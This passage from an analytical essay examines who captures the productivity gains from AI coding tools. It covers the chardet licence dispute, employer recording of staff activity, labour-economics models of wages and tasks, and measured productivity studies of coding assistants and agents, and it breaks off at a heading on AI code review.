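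Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same people before and after ChatGPT's release, and subtracted the change expected from careers getting longer. The weight of lasting advantage shifted by 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.23), so they detected no change but couldn't rule out a sizeable one in either direction. Their data end in September 2025, only months after agents began to spread. They studied how success is divided among contributors, so their result doesn't contradict the prediction by Koren and colleagues that there will be less success to divide.

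Reputation could lose value even if the ranking of contributors stays the same. In *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, Ye (2025) studied developers who work on the open-source projects of listed US companies. After Copilot's launch, junior developers with more exposure to AI put their effort into novel projects rather than more code. Ye argues that this is because employers learn less from competent-looking code when anyone can produce it. Among juniors who changed employers, the more innovative tended to move up and those who mainly wrote code tended to move down. These developers were company employees, but volunteers who hope their code will get them a job face the same problem.

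### Rewriting a program to escape its licence

Companies have always been able to avoid a licence they dislike by writing their own version of the program. The careful way to do this is a "clean room", in which one group writes a description of the original program's behaviour and another group, which has never seen the original code, builds a new program from the description. This used to be slow and expensive, but according to Willison, an agent can now do a version of it in hours.

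The best-known dispute over such a rewrite concerns chardet, a Python library that detects which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006, adapting code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. He published it under the LGPL, a licence that published modifications must keep. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has made every release since 2012.

In early March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0 of chardet, which he had rewritten with Claude Code. He replaced the LGPL with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice is kept. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* explains that he had wanted for years to get chardet into Python's standard library, and the LGPL was an obstacle. Pilgrim then reappeared to object that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. *Relicensing with AI-assisted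 rewrite* (2026) quotes his argument that the claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant, because the new version's makers had "ample exposure" to the old code.

Pilgrim has a point that the process was nothing like a traditional clean room, since Blanchard had worked on the old code for more than a decade and Claude had probably been trained on it. But the law doesn't require a clean room, which is a way of proving that nobody copied. Pilgrim would still need to identify protected expression from the old version in the new one. Blanchard ran a plagiarism detector and found an average similarity of 0.04%. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current version of the LGPL, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use that licence, and that he knew of nobody who had found material from the old version in it.

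Fontana's view seems stronger on these facts, although a detector that compares passages of code could miss a copied overall design. The essay *You never actually own a project, you merely look after it* disagrees, maintaining that rewriting the project with Claude gave Blanchard no right to relicense it. ShiftMag takes a middle position and objects mainly to his reuse of the name, the repository and the download listing. On that view, he should have started a separate project and let users choose it. Blanchard may also be unable to enforce even the MIT licence's one condition for much of the new code in the United States, because copyright there requires a human author.

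Cheap rewriting also reduces the value of licences that nobody disputes. Some maintainers publish a library under strict terms and sell exemptions to companies that can't accept them. Suppose the invoicing company would have to spend $12,000 to write its own replacement by hand. The maintainer can charge up to about that much for an exemption. If the cost of a replacement falls as far as the cost of the export feature did, the maintainer can charge only up to about $1,450, despite still owning the copyright.

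### Rebuilding programs from the finished product

Companies that keep their source code secret have some of the same exposure. They usually ship customers machine instructions, without the names and comments that make code readable. Decompiling a program means working backwards from those instructions to source code. An agent can write some source code, compile it, compare the result with the original and try again until the two match. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), this work suits agents so well because the check is automatic.

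Hobbyists had spent years rebuilding old video games in this way. By October 2026 they were using AI to do it much faster, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). That month decomp.dev, the site where many of them tracked their progress, announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work. The hobbyists had never owned the games or expected money from them, but they lost a shared project that had been worth doing because it was hard.

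404 Media also describes mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, which it says are in a legal grey area. A clone built only by watching how a program behaves is fairly safe under copyright law if it doesn't copy the artwork or text. Source code recovered from the program's machine instructions is riskier, because it can reproduce the original programmers' expression in another form. US courts have sometimes allowed decompilation as a step towards making compatible products, but that doesn't make it lawful to publish the recovered code.

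Starting a clone is also easier than finishing one. Malo and colleagues found 575 potential open-source alternatives to selected commercial products. One project they followed, Craft, produced 12 application repositories in 12 days, but these were early versions, and nobody had established whether they were complete or reliable. A company that depends on its spreadsheets would want to know both before cancelling a subscription.

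### Recording work as employees do it

Public code shows little about how programmers wrote it. To train agents that can operate a computer, AI companies also want records of people switching between programs, trying things and correcting mistakes. Employers are well placed to collect these records.

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) quotes an internal memo that invited staff to improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson told LeadDev (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026) that agents need real examples of how people use computers, such as how they navigate menus. RTÉ reports that the recording covers hundreds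 of websites, including GitHub, that US staff can't opt out, and that several employees called the programme "dystopian".

The employees may be reacting partly to surveillance, but they also have reason to worry about their bargaining power. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo from Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, describing a future where AI agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it. Companies used to lose an engineer's skill at finding faults in unfamiliar systems when the engineer left. If a model can learn even part of that skill from recordings, the company keeps that part. Employers had already trained AI assistants on the conversations of their best customer-support agents, with a similar effect.

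Other workers sell this kind of knowledge openly. Semafor reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 contractors, many of them in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and that about 40% were programmers creating examples of software work for its models. More recent projects have recruited from better-paid professions. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

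These contractors know what they are selling and can refuse the price, unlike Meta's employees or the programmers who wrote old GitHub projects. But they are paid only once. A programmer who spends 40 hours writing training tasks at $60 an hour earns $2,400, whether the resulting model is never released or does the same work for millions of customers.

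## How a productivity gain is divided: the economics

A programmer who writes training tasks for a fixed fee immediately gives up any share of later gains. A salaried developer does much the same, but only until the next raise or job offer. Over several years, developers' pay and job prospects depend on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper, which parts of the job AI takes over, and how easily developers and employers could do without each other.

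### Whether cheaper software means more programmers

Suppose AI lets each developer produce 30% more, and competition lowers prices proportionally. Fewer developers could now produce the same amount of software as before, but customers want more of it because it costs less. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

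Let *e* be this elasticity and *g* the factor by which output per worker rises, here 1.3. The price falls to 1/*g* of its old level, so customers buy *g*^*e* times as much. Each worker also produces *g* times as much, so companies need *g*^(*e* − 1) times as many workers. The number of jobs falls by about 12% if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises by 30% if *e* is 2.

An industry can move from one case to the other. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries to explain why manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more and then declined. Demand was highly elastic at first, so automation created jobs. People with few clothes, for example, bought more when cloth got cheaper. Demand later became satiated, and once people had full wardrobes, lower prices mostly didn't lead them to buy more.

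It's hard to tell how far along this path software is. Most software companies have long lists of features they haven't built, which suggests plenty of unmet demand. But these lists don't show what anyone would pay for the features, and customers have only so much time to learn new ones.

The formula also depends on prices falling. If companies produce 30% more per developer but keep their prices the same, customers have no reason to buy more, and the same sales require 23% fewer developers whatever the elasticity. Total employment in the profession depends on the elasticity of the whole market. An invoicing company that cuts its price before its rivals will win customers from them, so it may hire more developers even if total spending on invoicing software barely changes. Growth at the first companies to adopt AI is therefore weak evidence of growth in programming jobs overall.

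### How many tasks people keep

The demand formula treats a developer's work as a single activity that AI speeds up. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, instead describe production as a range of tasks, each done either by people or by capital, which includes machines and software. Their starting point is simple accounting:

total pay = value added × labour's share

Value added is what people and capital produce together, and labour's share is the part that goes to workers. Automation raises value added by lowering costs, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. It also reduces labour's share by shifting tasks from workers to capital, which they call the displacement effect. New tasks that people do better than machines raise the share again.

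In the simplest version of the model, labour's share equals the fraction of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 80% of the tasks at a software company, and AI then automates a quarter of those, leaving people with 60% of all tasks. Total pay falls unless value added rises by at least a third. If new work, such as supervising agents, brings people back up to 70% of the tasks, a rise of a little over 14% is enough to keep total pay from falling.

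Workers therefore have more to fear from automation that displaces them while saving little money than from automation that saves a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. The coding agent saves much more, cutting the cost of the export feature from $2,400 to $290. But if the AI vendor raised its fee from $50 to $2,100, the agent would save the company only $60 while still displacing 36 hours of a developer's work. An expensive agent can be worse for developers than a cheap one, because less of the saving is left to pay for other work.

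In the United States, displacement and new tasks roughly balanced each other for four decades after the Second World War. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. Programming is one of the new tasks they credit to computers. They infer these estimates from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital don't explain, and they assume competitive markets. If companies had become better at holding on to profits, that would appear in the estimates as automation.

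Automation can raise wages even as labour's share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove this for a competitive economy where labour's share starts above a level set by the amount of capital per worker. In the software company above, if value added rose by 50% while labour's share fell from 80% to 60%, total pay would still rise by 12.5%. Developers could then accurately complain that they get a smaller share of what they help to produce, even though they earn more.

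### Which tasks people keep

Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows that employment and pay nevertheless moved in opposite directions in the two jobs, a difference that counting lost tasks alone would not predict. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

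Autor and Thompson's explanation is that computers automated the easier part of accounting clerks' work, basic bookkeeping, and left them the problems that require training. For inventory clerks, computers automated harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left the counting and stocking.

In their model, a worker must be able to do all the tasks in a job except those done by machines, so the hardest remaining task determines who can apply. If a machine takes over that task, more people qualify, which raises employment and lowers pay. If it takes over the easy tasks, experts spend all their time on the hard ones. They produce and earn more, but the job employs fewer people relative to other jobs because fewer can do the remaining work.

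Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% relative to others. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% lower employment. Independently of these score changes, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs.

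The pattern is statistically solid, but changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth left after controlling for the other factors in the analysis. The word scores also miss expertise described in ordinary words such as "test" and "develop", as it often is in technical jobs. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise if lower-paid workers leave, and Autor and Thompson couldn't cleanly separate this effect from higher pay for those who stayed.

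Their model also assumes that demand is elastic. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because companies needed only so much accounting, rather than because few people could do the harder work. If the programming profession shrinks because the remaining work is harder, those who can do it should be able to charge more. But if it shrinks because customers have enough software, even very good developers may struggle to get a raise.

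Whether coding agents raise or lower pay therefore depends on whether writing code was the hard part of the job, which probably differs between developers. For a senior developer who decides how the parts of the invoicing program fit together, writing the export feature is a supporting task, and handing it to an agent leaves more time for the difficult decisions. For a junior developer whose job is to turn written instructions into code, writing that feature may be the most expert part of the work. Once an agent can do it, an accountant who has never programmed but knows what customers need in a spreadsheet can compete for the same work. The junior's pay may still not fall, because the agent also makes the junior more productive. For this reason, MIT (2026) lecture slides on the theory list pay as flat or falling when machines take over expert tasks.

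AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls this simplification and simulates AI's effects on the US labour market. In the simulation, moderate AI progress raises average wages by 28% and lowers the ratio between pay near the top and pay near the bottom by 24%. Simplification causes most of the narrowing, because it lets less skilled workers take jobs they couldn't do before.

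When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the average gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%, but the pay ratio still falls by 15%. The prediction that skill will earn a smaller premium therefore seems more dependable than any forecast of how much richer the average worker will be. Their inputs include language models' ratings of what AI can do.

Programmers who lose out can look for other work, but the jobs that require the most similar skills are often exposed to AI too. Fan (2025) estimates that, as a result, 20–50% of a change in labour demand passes through to wages. On that estimate, a 10% fall in demand for programmers would lower their pay by roughly 2–5%.

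### Employers' power over wages

Autor and Thompson, like Althoff and Reichardt, assume that competition forces employers to pay each worker the extra revenue that comes from employing one more. That would be true if everyone resigned as soon as a company cut wages by a cent. In practice, people stay after a small pay cut because they like their colleagues, don't know what other companies pay or can't find another job nearby. This gives employers power to set wages, which economists call monopsony even when there are many employers.

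*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) defines this power by the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, here called *s*. If *s* is 2, a company that cuts wages by 10% loses 20% of its workforce. The lower *s* is, the more easily the company can hold wages down.

A company that raises its wage attracts more workers, and each one brings in the difference between their contribution and their wage. But it also has to pay the higher wage to everyone it already employs. Townsend, an economist at Berkeley, works through the case of a single firm and finds that profit is highest when

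wage = contribution × *s*/(1 + *s*)

Workers get half of what they contribute if *s* is 1, two-thirds if it is 2, and 80% if it is 4. Most published estimates of *s* lie between 1 and 4.

This formula implies that if *s* stays the same and a developer's contribution rises by 20%, the wage should rise by 20% too, even if the employer is powerful, because the company now wants more developers and has to pay more to attract them. For pay to stay flat while contributions rise, workers' alternatives usually have to get worse. That may be happening. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) finds signs that employers' power has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI.

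Caldwell and colleagues point out that companies may also pay more than the formula predicts, either because a minimum wage requires it or because well-paid people work harder. A gap between pay and contribution is therefore poor evidence of how much power an employer has.

Many developers negotiate their salaries instead of accepting a posted wage. The result then depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. A developer with another offer, or who is the only person who understands the billing system, can ask for part of the gain. The simplest way to express this is

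raise = *b* × gain left after price cuts and tool costs

where *b* is the worker's bargaining share, between 0 and 1.

Who deserves the gain is a separate question from who gets it. In *Who keeps the AI dividend?* (2026), Pant, a software executive, argues that users' skill has earned them a share, because the same tool can improve or damage the work depending on who uses it. Pant rejects the employer's best case, which is that the company should keep the returns because it paid for the tools and took the risk of adopting them. Pant's claim is reasonable as a matter of fairness, but a skill raises pay only if it is hard to replace. If most developers can learn to direct agents well within a month, an employer doesn't have to pay extra for that skill, however much it contributes.

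### Dividing one developer's extra output

An invented example shows how these forces interact. A developer earns $150,000 a year and produces software that sells for $200,000, which leaves the employer $50,000 for other costs and profit. AI tools that cost $6,000 a year then raise the developer's output by 20%, to $240,000 at the old prices, so there is $40,000 of extra output to divide.

If nobody else has the tools, prices stay the same. The AI vendor receives $6,000 and the employer keeps $34,000 unless the developer negotiates a raise. If rivals adopt the same tools and competition cuts prices by 15%, the developer's output sells for $204,000. Customers gain $36,000 because they pay that much less for the same software. The vendor still receives $6,000, and the developer's pay doesn't change. The employer's margin falls to $48,000, which is $2,000 less than before it adopted the tools.

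The table below shows how the gain is divided for different falls in prices, assuming that the developer has a bargaining share of 30% and that the employer doesn't cut salaries when there is nothing left to share.

| Fall in prices | Customers gain | AI vendor receives | Left to share | Developer's raise | Change in employer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6,000 | $34,000 | $10,200 | +$23,800 |
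| 5% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $22,000 | $6,600 | +$15,400 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | +$7,000 |
| 15% | $36,000 | $6,000 | −$2,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |

Developers have less to gain from bargaining when prices fall. With no price cut, a developer who negotiated half the gain instead of 30% would earn another $6,800. With a 10% cut, the same increase in share would be worth $2,000, and with a 15% cut it would be worth nothing. A developer at a company with few competitors therefore has more to negotiate over than one at a company with many, even if both became equally productive.

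An employer that ends up $2,000 worse off still has good reason to buy the tools. If it refused while its rivals adopted them, it would sell the old amount of software at the new price, for $170,000, and its margin would be $20,000 instead of $48,000. So widespread adoption doesn't show that AI has made software companies more profitable. If no other vendor undercut the AI vendor, it could raise its bill from $6,000 to almost $34,000 before the employer would do better without the tools.

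The $36,000 estimate of customers' gain is slightly too high because it includes all the extra software at the old price. Some customers bought the extra software only because the price fell, so it was worth less than the old price to them. The true gain is between $30,000 and $36,000.

The example also leaves out hiring. With prices down 15% and output per developer up 20%, the industry needs about 10% fewer developers if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and about 15% more if it is 2. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.12 rather than 1, because prices have fallen a little less than productivity has risen. A developer who keeps the same salary in a shrinking profession hasn't lost money yet but will have less bargaining power in the next negotiation.

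### What each answer predicts

The rival accounts of who gains imply different combinations of wages, hiring, prices and profits. The predictions below are relative to what would have happened without AI.

| Who gains most | Programmers' wages | Hiring of programmers | Software prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Flat, although each developer produces more | Flat or falling | Little change | Software companies' profits rise |
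| Experienced developers | Rise for those with scarce skills | Shifts away from beginners | Fall a little | Software companies' profits rise a little |
| People who couldn't program before | Fall for trained programmers | Rises, with more untrained entrants | Fall | Depend on competition |
| Customers | Little change | Rises if demand is elastic enough, otherwise falls | Fall, or the same price buys more | Software companies' profits rise briefly, then return to normal or fall |
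| AI vendors | Flat | Flat or falling | Little change | Vendors' profits rise, software companies' barely change |
| Nobody much, because little has changed | Flat | Little change | Little change | Software companies' profits fall slightly because of tool bills |

Flat wages alone can't show that employers are keeping the money, because they fit four of these six accounts. If employers are keeping it, software companies' profits should also rise and stay high after their rivals have adopted the same tools. A first-year rise in profits would fit equally well with the account in which customers benefit, because competition takes time to bring prices down.

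Listed prices can also fail to show what customers gain. If the invoicing company adds the export feature and ten others without raising its $30 monthly subscription, customers get more for the same price. Someone who looked only at price lists would wrongly conclude that the company had kept the whole productivity gain.

A fall in the hiring of beginners could also have several explanations, and senior developers' pay helps distinguish between them. If senior pay rises while junior hiring falls, AI has probably taken over the easier tasks and made experience scarcer. If senior pay stays flat, companies may need fewer programmers, or may be cutting back for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates.

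## How much more software AI tools produce

The earlier example of a developer on $150,000 a year assumed a 20% rise in output. Published estimates range from fewer tasks per hour to nearly three times as many commits, largely because researchers measure different things. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses only five. The most important measure for working out who benefits is the amount of finished software that somebody uses, which is also the hardest to observe.

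### Felt speed and measured speed

The best-known attempt to time real programming work dates from early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It followed 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They each listed real tasks they needed to do, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined the tasks in advance, writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces with AI couldn't make them look more productive.

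Across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, the developers needed 19% more time when they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the reduction had been 20%. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, which made the developers' own knowledge unusually valuable. Earlier experiments had found large speedups on easier work, such as 56% on writing a basic web server. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other settings or later models. The gap between felt and measured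 speed remains more relevant, because it concerns people's judgement as much as the tools.

A follow-up published in February (METR, 2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, which is about 22% and 4% more tasks per hour. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are compatible with no effect.

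METR calls these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

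These problems probably make the measured speedup too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People were inclined to hold back those same tasks. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The comparison is about effort as well as time, and work that takes less effort may feel faster than it is.

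Self-reported gains are much larger. A METR (2026) survey published in May covered 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and truthfully report a large speedup, even though the project hardly needed a dashboard.

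Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR examined the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

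The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers capture most of the value of extra output. But if employees would pay for tools whose output belongs to someone else, they presumably value the tools partly for making their working day easier.

### More code and more pull requests

Cui and colleagues measured output using companies' records of what developers submitted, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Their field experiments tested Copilot, then still an autocomplete tool, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. On average, developers with access completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the gain as concentrated among junior developers, with little or none for seniors who knew their codebase well. According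 to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 13–22% at Microsoft and 8–9% at Accenture.

Researchers assigned access at random in these experiments, so the gain can't simply reflect the enthusiasm of people who choose to use AI. No equally large experiment has tested coding agents. Studies of agents mostly compare people who chose to adopt them with people who didn't, or compare adopters' work before and after they started using agents.

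Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, which offered them Claude Code and a command-line version of Copilot in early 2026. They estimate that engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and that the increase lasted through all four months of data. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% comes on top of any gain from the older tools.

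One company's attempt to double its output shows how much results can depend on the method of measurement. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

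He and colleagues attribute only about half of this growth to developers' own use of AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same month, is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods give increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the range is wide for a study with such detailed records.

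Although a target like this also gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, they don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They also didn't simply work longer, as they were active on only about one more day a month. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI accounts for 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests, as the 46% estimate implies, each additional one cost roughly $60 in fees, excluding review.

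The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This may help explain METR's 2025 result, because the developers in that study worked on large, mature projects. A start-up may therefore gain more from the same tool than a bank with thirty-year-old software.

### From commits to software that people use

None of these studies shows how much of the additional code became a product. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Demirer and colleagues, who studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed over the following 30 weeks. They drew the comparison group from the previous year because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using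 AI privately.

The table shows Demirer and colleagues' estimates of the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| What developers produced | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Agents working alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
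| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not applicable | 30% |

Most of the increase in code doesn't reach release. Lines of code are an especially poor measure of value, because agents tend to write longer programs to do the same job. But lines per commit didn't fall, so developers weren't inflating the number of commits by making each one smaller.

The combined column adds up separate estimates for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody observed one group of developers go through the whole 180% increase. The figures are also averages of individual percentages, which give occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The least active quarter of developers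 increased their commits by 217% after adopting interactive agents, compared with 62% for the most active quarter, so total output grew by less than the averages suggest.

Developers may also adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits showed a lasting increase of about 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Even if the timing of adoption explained the whole 23%, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain.

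The evidence on releases is weaker. Most developers in the data hadn't published a release in the weeks before adoption, and the analysis leaves them out. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Code's early users may simply have been more skilled.

They also counted new products in app stores. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's monthly count had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. There was no such growth on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

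People didn't use more new software as a result. In the three stores with usage data, each month's new products got no more total ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier months' products had. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps were worse, or people had no more time and attention for new ones.

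Demirer and colleagues conclude that large productivity gains have only partly reached software that people use. They go further and argue that the app-store data rule out the main ways consumers could have benefited. That claim is too strong, because ratings and downloads are weak evidence of how much an app is worth to its users. By these measures, a scheduling app with nine users would count as a failure even if it saved each of them an hour a week.

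App stores and public projects also leave out most of the software that companies sell to other businesses or build for themselves. Demirer and colleagues could identify only 24% of the users of agents that work alone in their public data, although the data captured 73% of those users' activity with the agents. If the invoicing company's accountants built a tool for their own team instead of buying one, it would be missing from every column of the table.

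### What companies finished

Chen and Stratton used companies' internal records from Jellyfish, a firm that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and link code changes to the tasks and projects they belong to. They compared firms that adopted AI at different times with each other and with firms that hadn't adopted it. They argue that the timing of adoption often depended on how long security checks and legal approval took, rather than on how fast a company was growing.

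After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects, of 12%, 9% and 5% respectively, and only the 9% increase in commits was statistically significant.

Finished work increased much less. Chen and Stratton counted tasks whose code had gone into use, as well as completed projects and features. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Counting tasks would miss a gain if each task had become more ambitious, so they also trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found that the average predicted time didn't change.

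These are averages for whole companies, including engineers who never used an agent, so regular users may have gained more. Averaging could also explain why code increased less than Demirer and colleagues found among individual adopters, but not the gap between code and finished work, since both averages cover the same companies.

A 12% gain would leave about half as much money to divide as the 20% gain in the earlier example. For a developer who produces $200,000 of software a year, a 12% gain would be worth $24,000 if prices stayed the same. After paying $6,000 for the tools, the company would have $18,000 left, compared with $34,000 from a 20% gain. If finished output rose by less than 3%, the tools wouldn't pay for themselves unless the company could save money elsewhere, such as by employing fewer people.

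Chen and Stratton detected no job losses from agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in companies' total employment, but their estimate for engineers is much less precise and is compatible with a fall of up to 13.8%. Because they compare adopters with other firms, they also can't detect changes that affected both groups, such as a general reluctance to hire beginners.

### Why faster coding does so little for the whole

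Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work to code review, which slowed down after firms adopted agents. Review is now a bottleneck that limits how much finished work the faster steps can deliver. A formula from Demirer and colleagues shows how severe this limit can be.

Suppose each stage of development combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as the time colleagues spend reviewing code. AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A*, while the human effort stays the same. The result of the stage then grows by a factor of

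[*w* × *A*^*r* + (1 − *w*)]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *w* is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so *r* is −3.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, so that *w* is 0.5, and AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 times its old level. Then 2.8^−3 is about 0.046, half of that is 0.023, and adding 0.5 gives 0.523. Raising 0.523 to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so finished work increases by only 24%.

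Better coding agents would barely help. As *A* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the result approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Even an unlimited supply of free code would therefore raise the result by at most 26% if human effort stayed the same.

This ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, it would be 2 if σ were 0.5 and 8 if σ were 0.75. It also depends on the weights. Equal weights are only an illustration, and the observed 30% rise in releases already exceeds the 26% limit. Demirer and colleagues' best fit gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to 1.59.

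But there are several stages between a commit and a release, and the gain shrinks at each one. With the values that Demirer and colleagues fitted, 2.8 times as many commits would lead to 1.52 times as many pull requests, 1.29 times as many projects and 1.19 times as many releases. The increases they observed were larger, at 2.5, 1.5 and 1.3 times. One reason may be that agents also help directly at later stages, for example by preparing pull requests. The researchers call the exercise suggestive because they fitted the two values to the autocomplete results alone and assumed the values were the same at every stage.

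The formula also assumes that people don't respond to the bottleneck. But a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. In the equal-weights example, if human effort at the later stage also rises by 50%, finished work grows by 80% instead of 24%. Once code is plentiful, another hour of competent review is worth far more than an even faster agent. This supports the account in which experienced developers gain, but only if review still requires their experience.

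### Letting AI do the reviewing

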